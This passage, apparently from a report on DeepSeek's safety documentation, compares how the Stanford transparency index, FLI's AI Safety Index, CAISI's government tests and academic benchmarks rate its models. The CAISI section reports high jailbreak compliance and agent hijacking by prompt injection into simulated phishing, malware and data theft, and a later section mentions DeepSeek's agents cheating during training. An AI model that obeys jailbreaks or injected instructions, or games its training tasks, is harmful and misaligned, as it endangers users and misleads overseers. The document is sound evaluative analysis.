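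The point for the division of computing is doubtful because DeepSeek says only that post-training exceeded 10% of an undefined "pre-training cost". The points for safety mitigations and intended behaviour both depended on the R1 paper's description of harmlessness training, but the V3.2 report has only the vaguer term "human alignment". The point for future plans came from a promise of multimodal features in V3's release note, and the scorers might not accept that promise a year later.

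DeepSeek would probably keep the point for data size. It doesn't say how much text it used in post-training, but the amount is probably small compared with the roughly 16.6 trillion tokens used to train the base model, and the index requires only one significant figure. The 2026 documentation PDFs wouldn't restore the two lost points, because they have no field for training time or hardware.

A fall of two to eight points is small given how much DeepSeek left out of the V3.2 report. The index scores whether a company discloses its training stages and objectives, and V3.2 can pass without disclosing any reinforcement learning settings. It would also gain no points for the detailed account of how DeepSeek made its agent tasks. V3.2 lost no points for the missing safety tests because R1 had already scored zero on those indicators. The index is useful for comparing companies but too coarse to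 measure how DeepSeek's documents changed after R1.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practices more broadly. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, and seven AI researchers and governance experts graded the companies in six areas.

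DeepSeek received an F overall, with a score of 0.47 on a scale where a D is 1.0 and an A is 4.0. Only Mistral scored lower, with 0.33. DeepSeek got a D− for both current harms and information sharing. It got an F for risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and existential safety (planning for AI that could threaten humanity's survival).

The institute gives several reasons:

- DeepSeek has no published safety framework, a document in which a company explains how it will identify serious risks and what it will do about them.
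- Its rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment", so the little credit it received seems to be mostly for what the law already requires.
- It leaves the most extreme risks to the government, which the institute calls "complete passivity".
- It has no clear governance structure or channel for whistleblowers.

These reasons explain why DeepSeek scored badly, but not why it scored worse than Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. The institute gives the same reasons, word for word, for those two Chinese companies, which both received a D−. It credits both with some progress, such as Alibaba disclosing more about its models' tendency to misbehave and Z.ai building some safety research into its products, but lists none for DeepSeek.

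The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave DeepSeek an F in July, with a score of 0.37. The grade rose to a D in the winter edition, then fell back to an F. The drop may not mean that DeepSeek became less careful, because the institute added two indicators for 2026, on safety incidents and military use, and each reviewer decides how much weight to give the evidence.

Evidence collection ended on 3 June 2026, so the grade could reflect V4 but not the cybersecurity scores or the account of cheating agents that DeepSeek published with V4.1-Flash in September.

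Companies outside China also received poor ratings. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that one American, one Chinese and one European company failed. Anthropic ranked first with only a C+.

Unlike the Transparency Index, this one is also based partly on how models behave. Its grade for current harms draws on public safety benchmarks and evidence on matters such as privacy and watermarking. The other five areas cover what companies do and disclose.

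### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, CAISI tested R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 on 19 benchmarks and compared them with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

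The security tests covered jailbreaks and agent hijacking, which uses prompt injection to divert an agent from its user's task. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports the main results.

| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests that the model complied with in jailbreak tests | 94%, for the DeepSeek model that CAISI considered most secure | 8% |
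| Agent hijacking | R1-0528 was 12 times more likely to be hijacked | Baseline |
| Repetition of Chinese Communist Party narratives | Four times the American rate | Baseline |
| Cost at similar performance | DeepSeek's best model | One model was 35% cheaper on average |

The hijacked agents simulated phishing, running malware and stealing data. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that DeepSeek's models were furthest behind in software engineering and cybersecurity tasks. A model that is weaker at cybersecurity may be less useful to attackers, even if they can get it to help more easily.

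The hijacking figure is for R1-0528 and can't simply be applied to V3.1, which had different post-training and more emphasis on agents. The jailbreak result, however, suggests that V3.1 probably didn't resist jailbreaks well. The "most secure" DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests, so either that model was V3.1 or CAISI judged V3.1 to be less secure than it.

Readers also can't tell from the phrase "12 times more likely" how often hijacking succeeded. The rate for R1-0528 would be 12% if attackers hijacked the American models in 1% of attempts, and 60% if they succeeded in 5%. Either rate would be serious for an agent with access to someone's email, but 60% would make the model unusable for that job.

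The evaluation had both political and technical purposes. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had called for it, and CAISI described Chinese models as "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that the US commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, called reliance on such models "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST's summary also covered price and popularity alongside security, though a model's price and popularity don't show whether it is safe.

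This framing is a good reason to examine which tests CAISI chose and how it presented the results. It is a weaker reason to reject the jailbreak figure, because DeepSeek, which had no motive to make R1 look worse, also found a high rate of unsafe answers in its own tests. Unfiltered R1 answered 85.9% of jailbreak prompts unsafely. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the tests used different models and questions.

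The test of political narratives is more open to bias because the evaluators had to decide which statements were inaccurate and which counted as Communist Party narratives. A fuller test would also measure how often models from each country repeat their own government's misleading claims.

GPT-5 came out seven months after R1, so comparing the two partly measures progress over that time. The comparison with V3.1 is fairer because V3.1 and GPT-5 came out in the same month. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are also available only through online services, which may include filters that DeepSeek's downloadable weights lack. That makes the comparison realistic for a company choosing between running a DeepSeek model itself and paying for an American service, but less realistic for people using DeepSeek's own filtered chatbot.

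The 8% figure covers the American models as a group, so it doesn't show how gpt-oss did on its own. That result would be the most informative comparison, because gpt-oss also has open weights. CAISI tested no open models from European or other Chinese developers, so its results can't show whether the weakness is specific to DeepSeek. In DeepSeek's own jailbreak test, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 did far better than R1, so open weights and a Chinese developer are not enough to explain the weakness.

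### Academic tests

Academic studies such as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* and *R1dacted* examined R1 and V3, not the later releases. An index from a University of Toronto website, EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, includes two later models. It gives V3.2-Speciale 65 out of 100 and V4-Pro 70, and grades both B. V4-Pro ranks just above Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and V3.2-Speciale ranks just below Grok 4.1 Fast.

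These scores are notable because DeepSeek published no safety results for either model, but they measure something quite different from CAISI's tests. EuroSafeAI derives its criteria from the EU's AI Act, the case law of the European Court of Human Rights and its own protocols. A model could score well on questions about rights and democracy and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks.

The scoring isn't entirely clear either. EuroSafeAI says it combines four equally weighted dimensions, but the table has three component scores for each model, and their average already equals the total. Speciale's component scores vary widely (50, 78 and 67), and its total of 65 is the lowest that earns a B.

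### Do open weights make documentation unnecessary?

One defence of DeepSeek's short documents is that anyone can download the models and test them. On this view, a safety report from the developer adds little, because outsiders can get the same information without trusting the company.

Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, outside testers can all run the same model and check each other's results. They can also fine-tune a copy to see how easily its refusals disappear, and they have less reason than DeepSeek to make the results look good. They don't need a paper to establish some technical facts. For example, Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek the point for a detailed architecture based on a configuration file published with the weights.

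DeepSeek's terms of use forbid probing its systems for vulnerabilities without permission, but researchers can download the MIT-licensed weights and test them on their own computers without asking. The index gave DeepSeek no credit for protecting good-faith researchers. The company had no public bug bounty programme, though its website gave an address for vulnerability reports.

Wan and colleagues distinguish openness, which is access to a model, from transparency, which is information about it. Their scores show that a company can have either without the other. Writer scored 72 for transparency without releasing the weights of its flagship model, while DeepSeek released R1's weights and scored 32. Open developers did better on average, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for most of that lead. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all finished in the bottom half.

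Testing the weights also leaves important questions open, such as whether DeepSeek removed dangerous material from the training data. If V3.2 answers a question about a dangerous virus badly, its training data may have lacked the relevant research, or its training may have taught it to withhold the answer. A tester can retrain the model to stop refusing and ask again. A good answer after a little retraining would suggest that the model already had the knowledge, but a bad one could mean either that DeepSeek filtered the data or that the tester didn't try hard enough. DeepSeek could help settle the question by describing its filters and how much text they removed.

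Outsiders can't see DeepSeek's internal results. For example, the reported cheating by V4.1-Flash's agents during training happened on DeepSeek's computers, in versions of the model that the company may never have released. A tester could look for similar behaviour in the finished model but couldn't determine how often it had occurred in training or which fixes had failed.

Outside tests can't show how DeepSeek decided to release a model. CAISI's jailbreak result doesn't show whether DeepSeek already knew about the weakness, or whether any test result would have led it to withhold the weights. Seven of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index disclosed thresholds for unacceptable risk, but DeepSeek did not.

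CAISI published its results 40 days after DeepSeek released V3.1 and 125 days after it released R1-0528. By then DeepSeek had replaced V3.1 with Terminus and, one day before the evaluation came out, released V3.2-Exp. Digital Watch reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by almost 1,000% since January. Late results can still persuade users to add a filter or choose another model, but only a test before release can give the developer a reason to fix the model before anyone has a copy.

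Outside testing is expensive to repeat. At one byte per parameter, V3.1's weights alone take up about 671 gigabytes, far more than a single graphics processor can hold. DeepSeek also updated its models often in 2025, and a result for one version doesn't necessarily apply to the next. DeepSeek already had the hardware and a set of safety questions it could mark automatically.

If DeepSeek published its test questions, settings and results with each model, an independent laboratory could check a sample and spend the rest of its time looking for dangers that DeepSeek had missed. Publishing this much detail would be unusual, since IBM was the only company in the Transparency Index whose risk tests outsiders could reproduce.
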